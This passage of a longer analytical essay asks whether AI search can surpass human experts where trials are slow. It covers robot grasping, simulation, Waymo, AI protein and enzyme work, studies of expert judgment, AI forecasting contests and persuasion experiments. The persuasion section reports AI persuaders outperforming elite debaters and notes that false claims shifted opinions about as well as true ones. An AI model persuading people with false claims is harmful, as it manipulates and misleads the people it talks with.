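With $c=36\%$, the factor is 1.3, which matches the 30% increase in releases. A share of about a third is plausible, so the gap could exist even if the code had no faults. The comparison is rough because 180% is the largest increase in activity, not a typical one.

Activity may also be a misleading measure. An AI tool can split a job into many small changes, or write code that a programmer later replaces, and both raise measured activity without bringing a release closer. Some releases may also come later, since code written this month may not reach users until next year.

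Downloads are an even weaker test of quality. They depend on how many people want new software and hear about it, and a better program may take users from another one. The lack of growth suggests that much of the new software didn't meet an unfilled need, but it doesn't show that the software was bad.

The work around the code seems the most likely of these explanations to account for most of the gap in releases, because it needs no assumption beyond an ordinary division of labour. To find out how much poor code contributes, researchers would have to follow individual changes and compare how often programmers undo or repair those written with and without AI. In mathematics, Lean can at least separate correct proofs from incorrect ones before anyone has to read them. Programmers usually have no equivalent, so the people who decide whether a program is useful must also find many of its mistakes.

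## Robots, cars and laboratories, where trials take real time

A robot arm's success at a task is nearly as easy to check as a proof is with a proof checker, but every attempt takes real time and wears down the arm. With cars and in laboratories, mistakes are also expensive and results are hard to interpret. Engineers have still made search work under these conditions, mostly by reducing the number of real trials. They have had much less success in shortening each trial.

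### Learning to grasp with real arms

Levine, Pastor and colleagues collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months for *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), using 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. Each arm reached into a bin of household and office objects while a camera recorded from above and behind it. People only switched the system on and changed the objects. The system automatically counted a grasp as successful if the closing fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart, or if pictures of the bin showed that the arm had dropped something back into it.

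The researchers used these attempts to train a network that predicts how likely a movement is to end in a successful grasp. The arm then searched for a good movement at every step:

1. The program proposed 64 movements, and the network scored them.
2. The program fitted a bell curve to the best six and drew 64 new movements from it.
3. After three such rounds, the arm made the best movement, took another picture and began again.

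The arm did this two to five times a second, comparing 192 movements each time without trying any of them or simulating the results. It relied entirely on its value estimate, like a chess program that looks one move ahead.

At first the arms moved at random and succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts. To see how much the extra data helped, Levine and colleagues trained the network on different shares of it and had an arm empty a bin of unfamiliar objects:

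| Grasp attempts used | Failures in 30 grasps |
|---|---|
| First eighth | 47.5% |
| First quarter | 36.7% |
| First half | 25.0% |
| All | 17.5% |

Each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by roughly a quarter to a third. The later data were also better, because the arms had become more skilled and recorded more steps per attempt, so the greater quantity explains only part of the improvement in the table. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed 50.8% of the time.

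Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used seven arms and about 600,000 grasps to train a system that picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. The method of Levine and colleagues succeeded 78% of the time in the same test, even with its own larger set of grasps. If that method's failures had kept falling at the rate in the table, it would have needed about 35 times as many grasps to match *QT-Opt*, or nearly six more years of collection. This is a rough extrapolation from a different test, but it suggests how many trials a better method can save.

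One improvement was that QT-Opt estimated the outcome of a whole attempt, up to 20 steps long, while the older network evaluated only the next grasp. An arm could therefore knock over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip on it, or push a block away from its neighbours. It got a point for lifting an object and a small penalty for each step, with no separate reward for these moves.

The choice of attempts mattered too. When Kalashnikov and colleagues trained only on 580,000 old grasps, the success rate was 87%. Adding 28,000 grasps, made with the latest policy while training continued, raised it to 96%, so less than 5% more data removed about two-thirds of the failures. The researchers think the new grasps corrected estimates that were too optimistic. A search tends to pick actions whose value the network overestimates, and carrying out those actions exposes errors that random grasps would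 rarely have revealed.

The project's length is also a poor measure of how fast the arms worked. Kalashnikov and colleagues collected the old grasps over four months but report only about 800 robot-hours, or about five seconds per attempt. The seven arms were therefore busy for only about 4% of the time, and faster arms would have shortened the project very little. The grasps came from several separate experiments, so much of the four months probably went into preparing and analysing them.

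Grasping skill depends on the robot, whereas a chess program plays equally well on any suitable computer. Levine and colleagues didn't expect their network to work on a very different arm, or to reach into shelves after practising only on flat surfaces. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) reports a reproduction of QT-Opt on a different robot. The reproduction used 559,642 grasp attempts recorded over five months, and it picked up 70% of objects when the robot had six tries to remove six objects. The original had scored 76% in a similar test with 28 objects and 30 tries. None of these experiments tested people, who rarely fail to pick up everyday objects, so they don't show superhuman performance.

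### A hand with 13,000 simulated years of practice

Simulation gives a robot far more attempts but creates a reality gap. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand for about 13,000 simulated years, long enough for 80 billion five-second attempts, 100,000 times as many as Levine's arms made. The training took several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 machines. An existing program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the hand only had to make the moves without dropping the cube.

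No simulator could reproduce the cube's friction and springiness exactly, so the researchers used many versions of the simulator, each inaccurate in a different way. This technique is called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, had used it to train an object detector on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. If the simulated pictures vary enough, the detector may handle a real one as another variation. The detector could locate real objects to within 1.5 cm.

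In earlier work, people chose by hand how much each property of the simulation should vary. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

1. Start with a single simulation, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one property, such as friction, and set it to the edge of its current range. Draw the other properties at random from their ranges.
3. Test the policy under these conditions, and average the results after enough tests.
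4. If the average is above an upper threshold, widen the range for that property. If it is below a lower threshold, narrow the range.
5. Keep training the policy on simulations drawn from all the current ranges, and repeat.

By the end, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the cube weighed between 36 and 158 grams. The network had a memory, so it could adjust to the conditions during an attempt. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, which took about 4 seconds. It also partly adapted when the researchers disabled one of the joints.

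A good score in simulation was a poor guide to performance in the world. Without randomisation, the network that watched the cube misjudged its orientation by about 4° in simulated pictures and 129° in real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. Akkaya and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested policies on a simpler task, turning a block to a requested orientation up to 50 times in a row:

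| How they set the ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Someone choosing between the first two policies by their simulated scores would have picked the wrong one. The real-world averages come from only 10 attempts each, but the gap between these two is large. Changes to the hand also mattered. A policy from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes, but it averaged only 4.0 on the rebuilt hand.

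Solving a thoroughly scrambled cube took 43 flips and turns. The best policy got at least halfway in 6 of 10 attempts and finished in 2. With so few attempts, the true rate of complete solutions could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The policy also needed a special cube with sensors inside. When it relied on cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

Small errors compound here, as they do in a long simulation. If the 43 steps are independent, the hand needs a success rate of $0.2^{1/43}$, or about 96%, at each step to finish 20% of the time, and about 99.8% to finish 90% of the time. Practised people can solve a cube with one hand in well under a minute, so the hand was far below expert level despite its 13,000 years of training.

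### Shorter practice and learned simulators

More recent robots have learned some tasks with much less practice. In 2025 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published experiments in which real robot arms learned tasks such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board. Each task took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, after which the arms almost always succeeded. A person first demonstrated the task and then took over whenever the arm had difficulty. A neural network trained on images classified each attempt as a success or failure. On average, the arms succeeded twice as often as arms trained only to imitate people.

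The experiments show that human help can replace many unguided attempts, and that one narrow skill may need only an afternoon of real trials. Levine's arms may still have needed their 800,000 grasps, because they had to handle objects they had never seen, while Luo's learned one job at a time with known parts.

Another approach is to learn the simulator by training a network, called a world model, to predict what will happen after each of a robot's possible movements, as MuZero's network did for board games. Meta released a world model called V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. It was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. To choose a movement, it predicted the results of hundreds of candidates and selected the one whose result was closest to a picture of the goal. The robot made that movement, and the system planned again. Each choice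 took about 16 seconds. In laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the robot picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, though people provided pictures of the intermediate steps.

V-JEPA 2 predicts a summary of the next picture instead of every pixel, so it can leave out details that don't matter. Stein had argued in 2018 that robots would have to plan this way. He described a simulated robot that looks for a destination in an unfamiliar building. Each action is to go to an opening at the edge of its map and explore what lies beyond, and the result is either reaching the destination or having to try another opening.

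Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corridor will certainly get the robot there in 100 metres. An office door 5 metres away has a 10% chance of leading to a shortcut with 80 metres left to go. Otherwise the robot has to walk back. If it tries the office first, the expected distance is

$$5+0.1\times80+0.9\times(5+100)=107.5\text{ metres},$$

so it should take the corridor. If the office had a 50% chance of leading through, the expected distance would be 97.5 metres, and the office would be worth trying. The robot can do this calculation without knowing what the office looks like. But it needs a good estimate of the probability, which has to come from experience of other buildings, and a different task needs a different set of abstract actions.

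Engineers can also use world models to test robots. In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported using its video generator Veo to predict how well eight versions of a robot policy would do at five tasks. The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials and found that the predictions ranked the versions well. A good ranking is enough to pick the best version, but factory operators also need to know how often that version will fail. The researchers also needed the real trials to find out whether they could trust Veo's predictions.

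### Waymo and the argument over simulation

Timothy B. Lee makes a broader version of this point in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. His argument has four steps:

1. Practice in a simulator helps only if the simulator is close enough to the real thing.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which details matter. People find out by watching how real things behave and fail.
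3. Building a good simulator therefore requires a lot of real data, which take time and work to collect.
4. So practice in simulation can't quickly carry an AI system far beyond human ability at such tasks.

Lee's main example is Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. In 2021 Waymo said that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Lee wrote that Waymo's cars already crashed much less often than average drivers but still had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. He argued that a computer would have to simulate an officer's brain as well as his body to simulate accurately how he directs traffic.

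Isaac King, one of Lee's readers, objected that the real world also follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. King argued that it differs from chess only in having many more possible moves, so a program could simulate it and train on the results. Lee accepts this for simple mechanical tasks such as handling a Rubik's Cube, but replies that for harder tasks a simulation also needs the right starting point. A general who wanted to simulate an invasion would need to know where the enemy's troops were and how high their morale was, and could not work this out from the laws of physics. A program that plays Hearts likewise doesn't know which cards the other players hold.

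King is right that there is no barrier in principle to building a workable simulator, but in practice computers can't follow a city atom by atom. Engineers have to simplify, so they need real data to find out which simplifications are safe.

Lee's argument is weaker when the approximate laws are already well known. He says that engineers must already understand a failure to build it into a rocket simulator, and could therefore simply avoid it. But a simulator based on general equations can reveal failures that its builders didn't foresee. For example, engineers can program the laws of fluid motion without knowing that fuel will slosh in a particular tank. The robot hand also shows that a simulator can get most details wrong and still be useful, if its errors vary enough. Lee's argument holds best for tasks that depend on how people behave, because there are no comparable equations for that.

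Some of his facts about Waymo are out of date. Its passenger service began using freeways in November 2025. That year, a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same areas, covering 56.7 million miles driven with no one at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own employees did the analysis, but the differences are large enough that its cars were very likely safer than average drivers on those roads.

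This still doesn't make them superhuman in the sense used here. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and the study didn't compare Waymo with the best ones. Deaths are also too rare for that many miles to show much about them. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of driving $m$ million miles without a death would be about

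$$e^{-0.012m}.$$

This falls below 5% only after 250 million miles, more than four times the distance in the study. Simulated miles can't replace the missing real ones, because their death rate is only as accurate as the simulator.

Waymo's cars also continued to have trouble with unusual situations. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many of its cars stopped in the road. Any one car rarely encounters situations like these, so a simulator would be most useful for them, but engineers also have the least data for simulating them.

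In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model trained on many kinds of video. The simulator can generate camera and laser readings for events that Waymo's cars may never have recorded, such as a tornado. This partly answers Lee's third step, since a company can use real data that others have already collected. But even if a simulated tornado looks convincing, the simulated drivers near it may not react as real drivers would.

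### Designing molecules and testing them

In biology, a computer can propose candidates much faster than a laboratory can test them. One common task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that the company's models had designed binders for 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, and for 14 of the targets at least one design worked. For at least four targets, the best design bound at least as tightly as any previously reported binder.

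pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives the success rates. When a model worked on all the targets in one session, 22.6% or 26.7% of its designs bound to their targets, depending on the model. The rate rose to 35.1% when each target had its own session. A typical project achieves 10% to 15%. The comparison with human designers is less certain. The researchers had deliberately chosen well-studied targets, and for four of the six targets that came from design contests, the AI had access to the entries. Anthropic told it not to use them.

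A higher success rate means fewer tests. If a fraction $h$ of designs work and the results are independent, a laboratory that wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-h)}$$

designs. At a success rate of 12% that is 24 designs, and at 35% it is only 7. But it takes about as long to grow and measure 7 proteins as 24, because the laboratory handles them side by side. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, designing a binder from scratch has historically taken protein engineers months per target. AI can shorten that work, but the physical tests still take weeks, whatever software produced the design.

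Adaptyv Bio expects AI systems to work in a loop, designing thousands of molecules, sending them to an automated laboratory and learning from the results. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described such a loop in February 2026. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. One mixture cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method. With six rounds, results could influence the next set of mixtures only five times.

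Drugs take much longer because they have to be tested in people. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI helped choose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. Work began in 2019, and the company had a candidate ready for safety studies about 18 months later. Results from a 12-week mid-stage trial appeared in June 2025. The trial had 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group with the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

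Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the margins of error overlapped, so the benefit could be due to chance. The drug needed a larger trial before doctors could rely on it. Choosing the candidate had taken about a quarter of the six years. If AI had chosen it instantly, the same results would have arrived in 2024 at the earliest.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

When the candidates already exist in a database, a computer can search them without waiting for a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that the company's AI agents had found the enzyme system this way, with only "high-level direction" from scientists. The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the natural system behind today's best-known gene-editing tools,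 as a strange pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 systems and narrowed these down to about 20. One agent noticed regularly spaced repeats next to the gene for an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Anthropic's estimate that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for such an analysis. The agents' combined working time was more than two years, so they saved time by dividing the work. They could do this because each sequence can be read independently of the others.

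The laboratory work had only begun. Perfil reports that Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into bacteria and confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses those molecules. They also had not shown what the system does for the virus, and nobody knew whether the system could edit genes.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group had not yet published its findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. More than a year before the announcement,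 the group had found the repeats that Anthropic described as Claude's key contribution. It had also analysed the 2022 data from infected bacteria that Anthropic's agents later used.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre said he couldn't be sure his work had played any part. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that it did, and that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme itself.

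Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. Another scientist told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years, and the newspaper reviewed messages and figures that documented the research. This doesn't settle whether Claude found the system independently. The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because two groups searching the same databases for the same kind of enzyme could easily find the same thing. Anthropic hadn't published its exact prompts, which would help outsiders judge how much guidance the agents had. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts.

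Claude's 21 hours shouldn't be compared directly with Mestre's four years, because he found the enzymes early on, also by searching, and then worked on what they do. If Claude did find the system independently, it repeated the early part of his work very quickly. But neither group had published an explanation of what the system does, and finding that out requires experiments.

### Why trials are slow, and what can help

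Trials outside a computer can be slow for four reasons, and the remedies work differently for each:

| Cause of delay | Example | More trials in parallel | Better simulation | Better choice of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process itself is slow | Patients take months to respond | Doesn't shorten the wait | Helps if it can replace some trials | Fewer rounds |
| Equipment is scarce | A laboratory has one testing machine | Requires buying more | Helps | Fewer trials per round |
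| Mistakes are costly | A car injures someone | Exposes more people to harm | Helps | Can avoid the riskiest trials |
| Results are ambiguous | A drug's effect is small | Reduces the role of chance | Helps only if the simulator is accurate | Can pick clearer tests |

The first two are easy to confuse, because both look like waiting. Suppose a project needs $R$ rounds of $n$ trials. Each trial occupies a machine for a time $m$, the laboratory has $k$ machines, and the samples then take a time $w$ to grow. The total time is

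$$T=R\left(\frac{nm}{k}+w\right).$$

Suppose a project runs five rounds of 1,000 trials, where each trial takes an hour on a machine and the samples in each round grow together for three weeks. The project takes about 45 weeks with one machine and 18 with ten. With a thousand machines it still takes 15, because growth alone takes that long, and only fewer rounds or faster growth could shorten it further. This is why more robot arms would speed up the collection of grasps, but more test tubes would do little to speed up the work on binders.

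Better choices can reduce both $n$ and $R$. QT-Opt is the clearest example, because its network learned far more from the last 28,000 grasps than it would have from another 28,000 random ones. Simulation can replace some of the rounds, but researchers have to check it against real trials, as Google DeepMind did with its 1,600 trials.

The risk of harmful mistakes also slows trials down. A chess program can lose a million games without harming anyone, but a car company has to expand cautiously, a few streets or cities at a time. Simulation is most valuable here, even when it isn't very accurate, because it can catch obvious errors before a car reaches the road. Luo's robot arms instead had a person ready to take over, but that requires one person for every robot.

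When chance makes the results ambiguous, more data helps only slowly. The uncertainty in a comparison between two groups of $n$ patients shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many patients. They can all take the drug at the same time if the company can recruit enough of them. More patients don't help if the trial measures the wrong thing. Drug companies often measure something that changes early, such as lung capacity after 12 weeks, because waiting to see whether patients live longer could take years. This gives them faster feedback but a less reliable test, since a drug can improve the early measurement without helping patients live longer.

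## Studies of human experts and of research output

Slow and ambiguous results make it hard for people to improve, too. A drug researcher who waits six years to learn whether a guess was right gets very little practice at guessing. Whether AI search surpasses human experts depends partly on how good those experts are, and they are often not very good where feedback is poor.

### When experience produces skill

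In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that some researchers admired experts while others thought them little better than beginners because the two groups had studied different tasks. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly looked at professions that judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. He listed weather forecasters, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters as good performers, and stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, court judges and personnel selectors as poor ones.

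A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never find out the answer. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on the lists of both good and poor performers, because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor, for example, may be reliable when assessing unpaid bills but much less so when looking for signs of fraud.

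In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that we should trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice to learn them, with rapid and clear feedback. The regularities can be probabilistic, as in poker, where a good bet often loses. The two agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent his studying people whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders.

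These conditions closely resemble the ones for successful search:

| What search needs | What an expert's intuition needs |
|---|---|
| Many trials | Long practice |
| A simulator whose results hold in the world | Regularities that still hold in the next case |
| A decisive checker | Rapid and clear feedback |

Misleading feedback does the same damage in both cases. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case appeared to confirm his skill.

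The main difference between human experts and AlphaZero is the number of trials they learn from. By one estimate, a chess master needs about 10,000 hours of practice. If a game takes an hour, that is at most 10,000 games, while AlphaZero played 44 million in training. Some tasks should therefore provide enough feedback for a person but not for a program that learns as AlphaZero did. Firefighting is probably one of them. Klein found that commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. They developed this judgement over more than a decade of fighting fires, but a program cannot practise on a million real house fires.

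### Formulas that beat clinicians

The resemblance counts against the claim, because if poor feedback weakens experts as well as search, a machine may need very little search to beat them.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the professionals had. A later review covered 136 such studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

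The reason is mostly that people are inconsistent. In a study from 1970, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgements and tried it on new cases. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. If whatever the formula leaves out is pure noise, then

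$$r_{\text{clinician}}=R\,r_{\text{formula}},$$

where each $r$ is a correlation with the true diagnosis and $R$ is the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the formula. With invented values of 0.4 for the formula and 0.7 for $R$, the clinician manages only 0.28.

Simple formulas were beating professionals at judging patients 43 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, in a field with no simulator and slow results. But the studies compared the formulas with ordinary practitioners, not the best ones, and the formulas' predictions were still often wrong. Kahneman and Klein also point out that a formula needs many similar cases and a reliable record of what happened. The formulas therefore depended on feedback, even if the clinicians rarely received it.

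It is hard to identify the experts in a field where nobody records results. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some research identifies experts by credentials or reputation instead of performance. A machine could outperform every expert in such a field without anyone being able to show it.

### Tetlock's forecasters and the limits of prediction

Political forecasting was long a standard example of expert failure. In a 2005 study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts of political events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such long-term forecasting is impossible. They argued that no one could have predicted how the twentieth century would have gone if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had produced girls.

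This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because experts and novices would also do equally badly if useful regularities existed but nobody had received enough feedback to learn them. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments suggest that this was part of the problem, at least for events less than a year or so away.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, builds his argument on those tournaments. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new type of missile by a certain date. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the scoring rule was

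$$B=2(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability given to "yes" and $o$ is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. In the first year the best volunteers, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. That is like always giving 65% to what actually happened, compared with 57%. In the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to 81%, though that year's questions may have been easier. They also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

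Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. They broke each question into parts and considered more causes than other people did. Sotala cites Klein's estimate that people can usually handle only about three causes in a mental simulation. A computer could handle many more, investigate several at once, and keep an explicit model it could correct after a mistake. Since the superforecasters gained a lot from considering somewhat more causes, Sotala expects a machine to gain further.

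He also argues that a machine could learn much of this without slow practice in the world. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents, and they get feedback by guessing each move before looking at it. A machine could study recorded conversations in the same way. He accepts that some fields, such as physics, would probably need new experiments.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence takes the opposing view, which Sotala quotes at length. Lawrence argues that uncertainty accumulates as we look further ahead, until more computing no longer helps. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at $\varepsilon$ and doubles every $\tau$ days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$. It is then useful for

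$$T=\tau\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

days. If errors double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by only 6.6 days, and measurements a hundred times as precise by 13.3. A faster computer can't make up for measurements that nobody took.

Lawrence is right that there is a limit, but it applies to people too, and Sotala replies that there is no reason to think they are close to it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. A machine can still get ahead of people, though the limit restricts how far. The limit also makes a small lead hard to detect. If one forecaster is on the right side of 50% for 72% of questions and another for 70%, and they err independently, it takes about 4,000 questions to distinguish the difference from chance.

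### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, announced in February that people still outperformed AI. On 5 September an AI won the company's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the contest had hundreds of entrants and that every question had an answer within about four months. One question was how much a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants could update their forecasts, and those whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

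Luck plays some part in any single win among hundreds of entrants, but it is a less likely explanation for AIs taking three of the top five places. If a tenth of the entrants had been AIs, and all entrants had been equally good, AIs would have taken three or more of those places less than 1% of the time. The real share of AIs may have been higher, and many AIs probably make similar mistakes because they rely on similar language models, both of which would make this result more likely to occur by chance.

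The entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, provides a better comparison. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on those questions, so AI does not yet count as superhuman at forecasting.

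Reports of betting profits are weaker evidence because people hear about bettors who won. One Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times as much, in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler who staked everything on one fair bet after another would have about a 1 in 55,000 chance of matching that. Among several hundred thousand such gamblers, a few would succeed by luck, though this developer may well be skilled.

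The AI forecasters are language models with added software that directs their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of colds in the United States would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. It searched for information and arguments, but it had no simulator that could show the year 2040. The outcome in 2040 will also be weak evidence of whether 7% was a good estimate, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen.

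The companies that make the underlying models trained them mostly for purposes other than answering these forecasting questions. Forecasting companies get faster feedback by replaying the past. They give the system only the information available before some old event and compare its forecast with what happened. Then they change its instructions and run it again on the same question. A person can't forget the outcome and try again. The method shortens the wait for feedback from months to minutes, though it can make a model look more accurate than it is if its training text included the outcome.

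Historical records can be used to check predictions of what happened, but not of what would have happened if people had acted differently, which a government needs to know when choosing between policies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions about how one event would change the chances of another, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists its author consulted thought that AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters.

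The Cup is also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of people who use AI. Good human forecasters already use AI for research, so the entrants who finished behind the bots probably included some who did. But the Cup didn't compare the bots with organised teams, so its result doesn't refute the prediction.

### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

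Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four controlled experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 participants in total. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

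| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

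In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's main advantage was that it could supply more information. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. When participants rated the proposals again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect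 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Neither the debaters nor the canvassers had practised this exact task with good feedback. Until the coaching, nobody told the debaters how far they had shifted anyone's opinion, and debating judges don't measure that. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and could see who donated, so they should have been skilled, but they had learned with potential donors, not in timed text chats with survey participants. They may be another case of experts who are good at one part of a task and weaker at another. Salespeople, politicians or a friend the listener already trusts might do better than either group.

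The researchers used general-purpose AI models and instructed them to persuade. For the policy proposals, they took the instructions from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which had tested eight strategies in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than just telling it to be persuasive. This was a small search with real trials, and it ran quickly because thousands of people could take part at once.

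The 2025 study also tested a more direct kind of search, using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of mind. At each turn, the reward model picked the best of at least 12 replies. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models but only 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. The 2026 models beat the debaters without this method. They had learned about persuasion from text and general training, as Sotala expected, and not mainly from trying arguments on people.

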